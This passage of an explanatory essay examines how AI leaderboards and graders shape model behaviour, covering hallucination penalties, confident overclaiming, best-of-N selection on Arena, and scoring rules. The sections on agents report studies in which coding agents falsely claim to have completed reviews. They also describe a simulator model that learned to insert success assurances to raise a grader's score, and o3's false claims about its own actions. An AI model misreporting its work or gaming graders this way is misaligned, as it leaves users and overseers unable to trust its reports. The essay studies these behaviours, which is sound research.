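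Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached second place in the index in November with a rate of 59%. If OpenAI could cut that rate to Carbon's 11% without losing right answers, the model would gain another 2.4 points, about half as much as it gained over GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates when the leaderboard launched, but its later flagships guessed more. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' September table and was one point behind GPT-6 Astra on the net score, even though it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer on nearly three-quarters of the questions it didn't get right. Claude Opus 5.5's hallucination rate of 50% is about the same as Claude 4.1 Opus's a year earlier.

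### Did the penalty cause the change?

The best evidence that the penalty influenced developers comes from Google and xAI, whose rates fell by 84 and 47 percentage points, respectively. GPT-6 Astra also moved in the expected direction. The penalty was large enough to affect who came first, so developers had a reason to care about it.

But developers facing the same penalty didn't all respond in the same way. OpenAI's rate rose by about 40 points over several releases before it fell, while Anthropic's has no clear trend. If the scoring rule were the main influence on guessing, it would be hard to explain why two leading models from late October, Carbon and Opus 5.5, had rates of 11% and 50%.

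One possible reason is that caution lowers accuracy more for some developers' models than for others. A model can abstain without losing many right answers only if it can tell which of its answers are doubtful. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about one point of accuracy, but in the training experiments by Gao and colleagues, penalizing errors halved the number of right answers one small model gave. Developers may also disagree about what customers want, or may have decided that the same effort would earn more points on the index's coding tests.

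The timing fits only loosely. Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared about a month after errors began to count in the index, and Google had probably done much of the training by then. In June 2026, the index reduced the relative weight of caution, which lowered the break-even probability from 87% to 65% for the example model with 60% accuracy and a 25% hallucination rate. Google's lowest hallucination rate came after that change.

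There is also no control group, because every major developer appears on the index. We therefore can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of other events in the same period. Kalai and colleagues had published their argument against accuracy scoring in September 2025. From November, Artificial Analysis ranked models by hallucination rate in a separate table, which gave journalists a number to cite in articles about dishonest chatbots. A developer might have wanted to avoid such publicity even if the index had not penalized errors.

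Google's recovery is some evidence against the idea that competition always makes models guess more. Google was under pressure to regain its place, and it did so with the most cautious model in the table. However, the recovery is little evidence on whether trailing developers gamble, because neither guessing nor abstaining adds much variance on a test with thousands of questions, and Google may have taken large risks in how it trained Argon.

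### Abstaining when the prompt asks for it

AA-Omniscience measures how often a model guesses after being told not to, an instruction most users never give. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess on SimpleQA, it almost never abstained, so a model that rarely guesses under one prompt may still guess often under another.

The index rewards a model for changing its behavior from test to test. HLE-Diamond uses accuracy scoring, and its prompt doesn't suggest that the model abstain. A model therefore scores highest by answering every HLE-Diamond question, even if it has to guess, and abstaining on the AA-Omniscience questions it doubts. It can tell the two tests apart by their prompts, and Artificial Analysis publishes sample AA-Omniscience questions that developers can practice on.

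A model that did this wouldn't necessarily be cheating, since following an instruction to be careful is useful. A lawyer who asks for an answer only if the model is sure would benefit from Argon's caution, but someone who simply asks a question might not. To test whether a model is cautious only when instructed, Artificial Analysis could run the same 3,000 questions without the instruction and compare each model's two hallucination rates.

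## How votes and graders reward confident overclaiming

Artificial Analysis can penalize wrong answers on AA-Omniscience because it has an answer key. Arena's voters don't have one, and neither do many of the language models that developers and testers use as graders. If voters or graders can't check an answer, they have to judge it by how it looks. That favors overclaiming, which means stating more certainty, knowledge or success than the model's evidence supports.

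### When a judge can't check the answer

Suppose a user on Arena asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. One model says yes and gives four tidy reasons. The other says it knows of no interaction but isn't sure about high doses. The user probably can't tell which answer is right, since they had to ask, so their vote is likely to depend on visible features such as confidence, length, layout and agreement with what they already believed.

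These signs carry some information, because people who know a subject can usually say more about it, and with more confidence. But a model can learn to produce them without knowing the subject. The top models' Arena ratings are so close that even a small advantage can change a model's rank.

### Confident wording and flattery

The most direct experiment on confident wording is in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to use either an authoritative, persuasive tone or a cautious, uncertain one. Paid raters marked factual errors in the results, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

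| Tone requested | Answers in which raters reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive answers contained errors about twice as often as cautious ones, but raters reported errors in them less than a third as often, even though the researchers had asked the raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Arena doesn't require its visitors to look anything up.

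A separate group's ratings of overall quality rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues note that the cause could run either way, since a good answer may simply sound more assertive. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating more than any other fault, while factual errors lowered it much less.

The models in that experiment are long out of date, but later studies have had similar results. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI graders gave more weight to style than to factuality and safety.

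Confident wording can also mislead a language model that reads it. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model answered questions that came with a note supporting a wrong answer. The model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher when the note was assertive rather than hedged, and 27 points higher when the assertive note also gave a false rationale. The experiment tested only one model, and it tested that model on answering questions rather than grading.

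People also tend to reward agreement. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes work by Sharma and colleagues on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in which answers that matched a user's stated view often earned higher ratings. It also covers a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their randomized experiments, participants preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more.

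### Length, formatting and style control

The effect of length is easier to measure. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 models. They compared answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts or raters don't explain the results. The table shows how much the rating (from 1 to 100) changed with an increase of one standard deviation in each feature.

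| Feature of the answer | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Cautious phrases | +0.1 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.1 |

People also perceived longer answers as more factual. Some of the preference for length may be sensible, because longer answers can contain more useful detail. The analysis is new, but the ratings are from late 2023, so current users may have different preferences.

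LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, tried to remove such effects from its ratings. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the method is to add style to the Bradley-Terry model as a set of covariates, which are extra variables that can account for part of a result:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

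The *z* terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. Each γ measures how strongly the corresponding difference affects votes. For length, LMSYS divides the difference by the total length of both answers and then normalizes the result. A gap of 20 tokens therefore matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS estimates the γ values and the models' strengths together, so a model no longer gets credit for votes that its style can explain.

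Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. One unit of the normalized length difference raised the chance of winning an even matchup from 50% to 56%, equivalent to 43 rating points. The coefficient for lists was 0.031, equivalent to about 5 points. Some models' standings changed a lot once LMSYS applied the correction.

| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
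| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

LMSYS warned that the correction could also remove credit for real quality if better answers tend to be longer. But AI graders, at least, seem to have given length too much weight. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) found that removing the effect of length from one AI grader's verdicts raised their correlation with Chatbot Arena's rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena did not yet correct for style, so the grader had apparently favored long answers even more than human voters did.

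Arena still uses style control and has tested more covariates. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emojis and emotional tone as covariates, after finding that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose. In May 2026, Arena introduced covariates for an answer's position on the screen and for whether its model came from the same developer as the conversation's earlier replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

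None of these covariates measures assertiveness. The tone categories don't capture it either, because a calm false statement and a calm admission of doubt could both count as neutral. Adding assertiveness to the formula would remove the average advantage of confident wording, but it would treat justified and unjustified confidence alike, because telling them apart requires checking whether the answers are true.

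### How training picks up the same signs

Developers use ratings to train models as well as to compare them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If raters prefer answers that sound confident, the chatbot can learn to sound confident.

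A small share of biased ratings can have this effect. In *From Lists to Emojis*, biased examples making up less than 1% of the data were enough to introduce a significant preference for certain formats. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with human feedback, was more assertive than other models whose answers were of similar quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

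In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a clearer case from the Qwen-AgentWorld project. A model that simulated the output of software tools learned to insert assurances of success, which raised its scores from an AI grader without making its predictions more accurate.

A confident tone can't fully replace content. Yang and colleagues also cite tests in which a fixed, persuasive reply with no information about the task beat GPT-4's answers less than 1% of the time.

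### Agents that report unfinished work as finished

An agent may take hundreds of steps, and its user may read only the final report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate these reports are. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a company's code before a release, and to explain what the review had covered. All the files fit within each model's memory, and a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read.

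In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. The table shows what agents reported in those incomplete runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
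| All 12 models | 68% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

The false reports hid real failures. Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users had been warned.

Smyth and colleagues made the five tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Real conversations between software developers and coding agents provide a better estimate. In these conversations, Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports.

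Some false reports are probably honest mistakes. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents that controlled robots wrongly claimed success on 15% to 34% of their failed attempts, depending on the setup. They had to judge the outcome from camera images and sensor readings, and may have misread them. It is harder to excuse a coding agent's claim to have read a file it never opened, because the agent's own record shows what it did.

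Many agent benchmarks don't score the agent's report of its work. Terminal-Bench, for example, runs checks on the finished work, so an agent that fails gets zero whether or not it admits the failure. A false claim of success isn't penalized, just as a wrong answer isn't penalized under accuracy scoring, but it isn't rewarded either. It can raise the score only when the grader relies on the report.

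### Whether graders notice

Suppose a false claim of success earns 1 point if the grader misses it and 0 if the grader catches it, which happens with probability *q*. An honest report of partial work earns *h*. Overclaiming then pays on average whenever

$$1 - q > h$$

If honest partial work earns 0.3 points, the grader has to catch at least 70% of false claims to remove the incentive to overclaim. If partial work earns nothing, the grader has to catch all of them.

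Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five AI graders on customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, where a database showed whether the agent had succeeded. Agents reported success in 36% of the tasks they failed. When the graders compared a false report of success with a true one, the best grader identified the false one only about 64% of the time, when guessing would get 50%.

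The graders were also biased against honesty. When they compared two failed attempts, they usually rated the one in which the agent admitted failure as worse. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote honest admissions in a confident style, which changed the graders' verdicts in roughly 20–25% of cases. An agent trained on such verdicts would get a lower reward for admitting failure.

These graders included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each coding agent's report and work records, along with a guide to common kinds of false claims. The model scored 93% at sorting faithful from unfaithful reports (macro-F1, which weights both kinds equally). It scored about 80% with the same records but only a simple request to find false claims. Access to the records can't fully explain the better results, because most of Advani's tests also gave graders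 the full record. The newer model, the guide and the different tasks may all have helped.

Better graders may not be enough to change agents' behavior. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that o3, a 2025 model, made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a full review in 48% of their incomplete runs.

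### Citations that the grader can't open

AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, could reward overclaiming because its grader cannot check sources. Its 91 tasks are based on long business projects with thousands of source files. An AI grader marks each rubric item as passed or failed, but it is given only the agent's finished work. Artificial Analysis therefore instructs it not to fail an item "merely because you cannot open or cross-check a cited source", and to judge citations on whether they are "present, specific, and well-formed".

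This instruction may keep a grader from rejecting honest work just because it can't open the files, but it could also let through an invented reference to page 12 of a board memo. The risk is limited because the grader must still fail materially wrong items and would catch a false figure if the rubric contained the correct one. It isn't known whether any model has gained points by inventing sources. The firm is stricter in a separate legal test, where a material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero.

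The rest of the AA-Briefcase score comes from comparing two models' work separately on depth of analysis and professional presentation. This may keep polish from influencing the verdict on substance. *Style Over Substance* reports that scoring each quality separately made AI graders better at judging factual accuracy but didn't significantly improve ratings from crowds.

### What people reward without a leaderboard

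The people in the studies by Hosking and colleagues and Chen and colleagues weren't voting on a leaderboard, so a ranking can't explain why they preferred confident and longer answers. A developer that trained a model on private ratings from its own customers could end up with a model that writes the same way. It also doesn't matter much whether the prize depends on rank or score, because a style that wins more votes raises both.

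But people don't always reward confidence. Cautious phrases made no difference to ratings in Chen's data, which suggests that a model can express some doubt without losing votes as long as it still answers. In Hosking's experiment, Cohere's Command 52B had the highest average quality rating and was also the least assertive for its level of quality. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* cites a 2025 study in which readers often preferred answers that sounded less human.

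A ranking can still strengthen the incentive. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues write in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) that arena rankings affect publicity, funding and which models people use, so a few extra points from style may be worth more to a developer than the same improvement in a private survey. None of these studies measures how much more, so the share of overclaiming that comes from rankings is unknown.

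Votes also record a first impression. An Arena visitor who discovers an error a week later has already voted, whereas a paying customer can still cancel. In the conversations that Yang and colleagues studied, users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages about a false report, compared with 18% of messages in other conversations. Excluding the messages that first challenged the report, the share was still 31%.

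## Testing many variants and publishing the best

A developer can benefit from variance without making any model guess more often. It can train several versions of a model, test them all, and publish only the one that scores highest. This is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of versions. A wide spread in scores helps the developer because the low scores stay private.

### How much selection adds

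Suppose the scores of the N versions are independent and follow the same normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest score is less than *z* standard deviations above the mean only if every version scores below that point, which has probability Φ(*z*)^N. For ten versions, this probability reaches one half when *z* is about 1.5. Averaging over all values of *z* gives the expected highest score:

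$$E[\text{highest score}] = \mu + e_N\,\sigma, \qquad e_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the normal curve at *z*. The multiplier *e*_N depends only on the number of versions.

| Versions tested | Multiplier | Expected gain if σ is 5 points | Expected gain if σ is 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 23 |
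| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 13 | 38 |

Each extra version adds less than the one before. Going from 3 versions to 27 multiplies the gain by about 2.4, while tripling the standard deviation triples it. A developer that can test ten versions therefore has reason to make them very different, even if that lowers their average somewhat. Ten versions with a standard deviation of 15 have a higher expected best score than ten with a standard deviation of 5, unless their average is more than 15 points lower.

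Choosing the best version raises the score only to the extent that the versions differ. If all ten come from a base model that turned out badly, they will all score badly, and choosing the best won't help much.

Publishing the best of several variants raises the expected score, so a developer would want to do it even without rivals. It can also change who wins. In the earlier example of two developers, the one trailing by 3 points had a 23% chance of first place with a standard deviation of 4. If it tested ten such versions and published the best, while the leader had only one model, its chance would be about 90%, higher than it could reach by increasing variance alone.

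### Skill and luck in the winning score

Scores differ partly because some versions are better and partly because the test measures each version with some error. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and the measurement error has one of 9. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{12^2 + 9^2} = 15$$

The best of ten measured scores is on average 23 points above the mean. True differences between versions account for 64% of the variance (144/225), so about 15 of those points are real and 8 are luck. If the leaderboard scored the chosen version again with new votes, the version would on average lose the 8 points and keep the 15. But those 15 points only mean that the version does better with the leaderboard's voters. If voters like long, confident answers, selection will favor a version that writes them.

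With more votes, luck contributes less to the gain from choosing the best version. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the same formula to Arena. Choosing the best of 27 versions added about 45 points when each had few votes, but only about 10 when each had the median number of votes for models at launch. Even 10 points is more than the 7-point gap between first and second place in November 2026.

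Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing three carefully chosen votes out of 57,477 changed which model ranked first in one set of Arena data. Random changes barely affected the overall ranking, so the result mainly shows how close the top two models were.

The top score on a leaderboard would be inflated even if every developer entered only one model, because it is the highest of many uncertain scores. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this inflation on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of tasks and ranking the models again. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases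 were smaller than 0.9 points.

A developer that tries many versions on a public benchmark adds a second round of selection. It doesn't need permission from the people who run the leaderboard, and outsiders can't count the attempts.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Arena's voters are harder to reproduce in-house, so a developer that wants to use their votes to choose a version needs the site's cooperation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, had let some developers test several unreleased versions under code names, publish the score of one, and withdraw the rest.

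To count these versions, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. They identified 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and one from the startup Reka, but none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image understanding, for a total of 43.

If each company had chosen a single winner from its versions on the main leaderboard, the expected gain would have been 2.0 standard deviations for Meta, 1.5 for Google and zero for Reka. These figures are upper limits, because a company may test versions of several products at once. Google's ten versions, for example, included both Gemini and Gemma models.

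The counts are also approximate, since a model can be wrong about who made it. They cover only three months, during which Meta was preparing to release its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in relatively few battles.

Singh and colleagues did not have the private versions' scores, so they estimated the benefit of selection with a simulation and a live test. The simulation is weak evidence because the paper reports its results inconsistently. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. If scores are normally distributed, the first figure would require a standard deviation of 65 points and the second only 27.

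The live test is more informative. The researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of Cohere's models, without telling the site they were the same. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models ranked between them. This difference was due to luck, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Those intervals also overlapped slightly, so part of the 38-point gap may be luck too. Still, choosing between two versions was enough to move a model several places, at least in a crowded part of the table.

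Private testing also lets a developer learn from the prompts that Arena's visitors send to each version. Singh and colleagues experimented with raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts and judged by an AI model. Its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. A developer with many private versions can therefore get better at training models that Arena's voters like, as well as at choosing the highest-scoring version to publish.

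### Llama 4 and the arena's response

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with an Arena entry that ranked behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's own materials described the entry as an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick "optimized for conversationality", according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in the blog post *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026). The entry used more emojis and gave longer, more polished answers than the version of Maverick that Meta released publicly.

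People who looked up Maverick on the leaderboard saw the score of a model they couldn't use. A developer could produce the same mismatch with a single specially tuned version, so the case is not in itself evidence of best-of-N selection. Meta may have chosen its entry from the 27 private versions because it scored highest, but there are no public scores to confirm this.

Singh and colleagues asked the site to permanently publish the score of every version it tests and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. For a single round of testing, reducing the number of versions from 27 to 3 would cut the expected gain from picking the best from 2.0 to 0.85 standard deviations. Publishing every score would not lower the best one, but readers could see how many attempts it took.

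The site's operators published a reply, and Fleisig and colleagues describe the extent of the problem as debated. Hays, Li and colleagues wrote in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that Arena still offered private testing in March 2026. They point out that private testing can't inflate a score through luck if the site ranks the released model only on new votes. In the example with ten versions, this rule would remove the 8 points that come from luck but leave the 15 that come from real differences.

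### Entering copies in public

Banning private tests would not stop a developer from openly entering several nearly identical models and advertising whichever ranks highest. Hays and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which the entries are exact copies. Each copy receives its own votes, so each gives the developer another chance to rank high by luck. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead, it has 5 of the 14 entries and a 36% chance. With a single entry, it would have to quadruple its standard deviation to get the same improvement.

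A copy also battles every other model, which can raise or lower its developer's chances. Hays and colleagues proved that this effect becomes negligible with enough models and votes. An extra copy then benefits the developer whenever the model has a real but uncertain chance of winning a leaderboard the developer cares about.

To see how much copying would help in practice, the researchers treated Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true scores and simulated new votes. Some models gained seven or more places from one extra copy. The largest gains came on specialized leaderboards such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes per pair. The very best models gained almost nothing, partly because they had little room to rise.

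This simulation assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes voters perfectly. In real data, some models do unusually well against particular opponents. Fleisig and colleagues found that a developer could exploit this by entering copies of other companies' models. If model C usually beats a rival but loses to the developer's own model, extra copies of C lower the rival's ranking. In a set of about 100,000 Arena votes, adding ten copies of whichever model helped it most raised one entry from 19th place to 4th, though most gains were between one and seven places.

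#### Making developers choose first

The remedy that Hays and colleagues propose, called You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models. The site estimates scores from the votes as usual, then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. If $\hat R$ is an estimated score, the corrected score of model *j* is

$$\check R_j = \min\{\hat R_k : k \text{ is } j \text{ or a model that its developer ranked above } j\}$$

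Suppose a developer enters two identical copies of a model and ranks the first above the second. If the votes give the first copy 1,490 and the second 1,510, the site lowers the second to 1,490. If the scores are reversed, the first copy keeps its 1,510. In both cases, the developer's highest score is the one the first copy earned, so entering the second copy gives the developer no extra chance at a lucky high score. This works even if the site doesn't know which models are copies.

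In simulations where developers ranked their own models correctly, the average gain from extra copies was about zero, although a few models still rose by around two places because the copies affected other models' scores. The corrected leaderboard was also closer to the true order than the ordinary one. This remained true when developers made moderate ranking errors, but not when the errors were very large.

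Developers may have reason to misreport, however. A company might have two models of similar quality, the slightly weaker of which is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it. Only that model can win the open-weight leaderboard. If the company ranks its stronger model first, an unlucky score for that model will also pull down the open one, so the company would do better to rank the open model first. Hays and colleagues show that applying the cap separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, though two models could then appear in a different order on different leaderboards.

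Another weakness of the theory is that it assumes all models enter at once. On a live site, a developer could enter a copy, see how it scores, and keep adding new copies at the top of its list until one does well.

The mechanism also preserves much of the gain from private testing. A developer that has already tested ten versions can name the best one first. New votes would remove the luck from its score, but the developer would still benefit from having made its versions as different as possible.

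### Tuning models for the test

Developers can also raise a score by training a model on material that resembles the benchmark. This takes effort rather than luck, but rewards for rank encourage it too. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyzes it as a game in which each model has an underlying quality and each developer chooses how much to tune for the test. Each additional round of tuning raises the score by less, and the reward depends only on rank.

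According to the paper's abstract, current benchmarks create games with no Nash equilibrium, or stable set of choices. A race between two developers shows why. Suppose A's model is slightly better than B's, first place is worth 10 more than second, and B can overtake A by spending 2 on tuning if A hasn't tuned. When neither has tuned, B will spend the 2 and take the lead. A then tunes to get it back, and both keep raising their spending until overtaking A would cost B more than 10. B is then better off spending nothing. But that leaves A with no reason to keep tuning, and if A stops, B can again take the lead for 2.

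With more developers, Chen and colleagues first prove that the ranking in any equilibrium must follow underlying quality. The developer in last place then gets nothing for its tuning, so it would stop. The one above it is now safe without tuning and would stop too, and so on up to first place. The only possible equilibrium is therefore one in which nobody tunes, and it is stable only if

$$c(e_r) \ge R_{r-1} - R_r \quad \text{for every rank } r \text{ below first}$$

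where *e*_r is the effort that the developer in place *r* needs to overtake the model directly above it, *c* is the cost of that effort, and *R*_r is the reward for place *r*.

The theorem is narrower than the abstract suggests. It shows that there is no equilibrium if some developer can move up a place for less than the place is worth. In their worked example, Chen and colleagues assume that value instead of measuring it on a real leaderboard. They also consider only fixed choices, so the proof doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which developers choose their effort at random.

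#### The same tuning for every model

Under the proposed remedy, tune-before-test, the leaderboard's operator gives every model the same extra training on the benchmark's task before scoring it. Because tuning has diminishing returns, a developer then needs more of it to achieve any further gain. With enough shared tuning, no developer can profitably overtake the model ranked above its own. The game then has a single equilibrium, in which no developer tunes for the test and the ranking matches the models' quality.

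Chen and colleagues tested their assumptions on five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, using size as a stand-in for quality. One of the tests was Winogrande, in which models work out what a pronoun refers to. With no shared tuning, one model needed 18 extra training steps to overtake another. After 3,000 shared steps, it needed 384,668. That figure is extrapolated from curves fitted to runs of at most 3,000 steps, so its exact size means little. But much less shared tuning might be enough. If moving up a place were worth 1,000 steps of effort, about 4 shared steps would remove the incentive in their example.

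The analysis leaves out luck, because it treats scores as exact and assumes that developers know the quality of one another's models. The evidence comes from one family of fairly small models. An operator would also need to train every model it ranks, and companies that keep their models' weights private might not allow this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that shared tuning costs the operator money and that the resulting score partly measures how well a model adapts to extra training. Most customers use a model without training it further, so that score may be less relevant to them.

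Shared tuning could also reduce the gain from best-of-N selection. Versions that differ only in small adjustments for the test should score more alike after the same training, so the best score would be closer to the average. Shared tuning would not remove measurement error, so a developer could still benefit from a lucky score.

### Do trailing developers select more?

No published data show whether developers that are behind test more versions than those in front. The closest evidence is the set of counts from Singh and colleagues, but they did not compare the counts with rank, and the data cover the run-up to a major Meta release. Meta's 27 versions might reflect pressure to catch up, or just the timing of that release. The other counts don't suggest a simple link with falling behind, since Google tested ten versions and the much smaller Reka tested one.

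In theory, leaders also have reason to test several versions and publish the best. If both developers in the two-developer example each tested ten versions, with scores having a standard deviation of 1, the expected gap would stay at 3 points. The leader's chance of losing would fall from 2% to well below 1%, because the best of ten scores varies less than a single score. There is some evidence that leaders did publish the best of several versions. Google took first place on Chatbot Arena on November 14, 2024, OpenAI replaced it on November 20, and Google regained the lead a day later with another version of Gemini. Singh and colleagues argue that a company is unlikely to top the table twice in a week unless it is testing several versions at once, but this evidence is circumstantial.

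Contests among people are a loose comparison. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) studied nearly 1,500 programs from machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle. It distinguished creative work from routine ways of raising a score, such as trying many settings and keeping the best. The paper's theory predicts that competition leads only weaker contestants to put too much effort into routine methods. Stronger contestants in the data did about 50% more creative work, but the amount of routine work did not differ measurably between the groups. This is weak evidence against the idea that contestants who are behind try more variants and keep the best. It doesn't test the theory directly, because the theory compares each contestant's effort with what the same person would do without competitors.

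Raman and colleagues found that developers improve most where they lag, but that doesn't show whether lower-ranked developers try more versions. A better test would compare the number of private versions behind each release with the developer's rank at the time. Differences in funding would complicate the comparison, because a leading company can usually afford to train and test more versions than a struggling one.

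## Scoring rules that make guessing unprofitable

Limits on private testing and copying would not remove the incentive to guess, which comes from how a test scores each answer. A test designer can remove that incentive by scoring a wrong answer lower than an abstention. Other designs score the model's stated confidence, give no credit for work with a serious error, or require the model to succeed several times in a row.

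### Deducting points for errors

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero when *p*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*, so the break-even probability is

$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Error penalty *L* | Break-even probability *t* | Expected score for an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
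|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A test can create the same incentive without deducting points by giving 1 for a correct answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* converts them back to 1, 0 and −*L*. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

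Either version works only if the model can judge *p*. An overconfident model will keep guessing and lose points until its developer trains it to do better.

### Penalties in human exams

The SAT, a US college entrance exam, used to deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer. On a question with five options, that penalty set the break-even probability at 20%, the chance that a blind guess is right. A student who could rule out one option had a 25% chance and gained 0.06 points on average by guessing, so the penalty discouraged only blind guesses.

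The College Board, which runs the SAT, announced in 2014 that it would drop the test's penalty for wrong answers in 2016. According to Education Week, the aim was to take some of the strategy out of the exam. The rival ACT had no penalty and had overtaken the SAT in popularity, and a critic of standardized testing told Fortune (*The real reason behind the SAT revamp*, 2014) that the College Board was copying the ACT to regain market share.

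EdSurge's *Do New SAT Scoring Rules Reward Guessing* (2014) reports the journalist Walt Hickey's objection that guessing would add noise to the scores. Twenty blind guesses on five-option questions yield four right answers on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. In Chance's *Musing About Changes in the SAT*, a former employee of the company that produced the SAT expected only a small effect.

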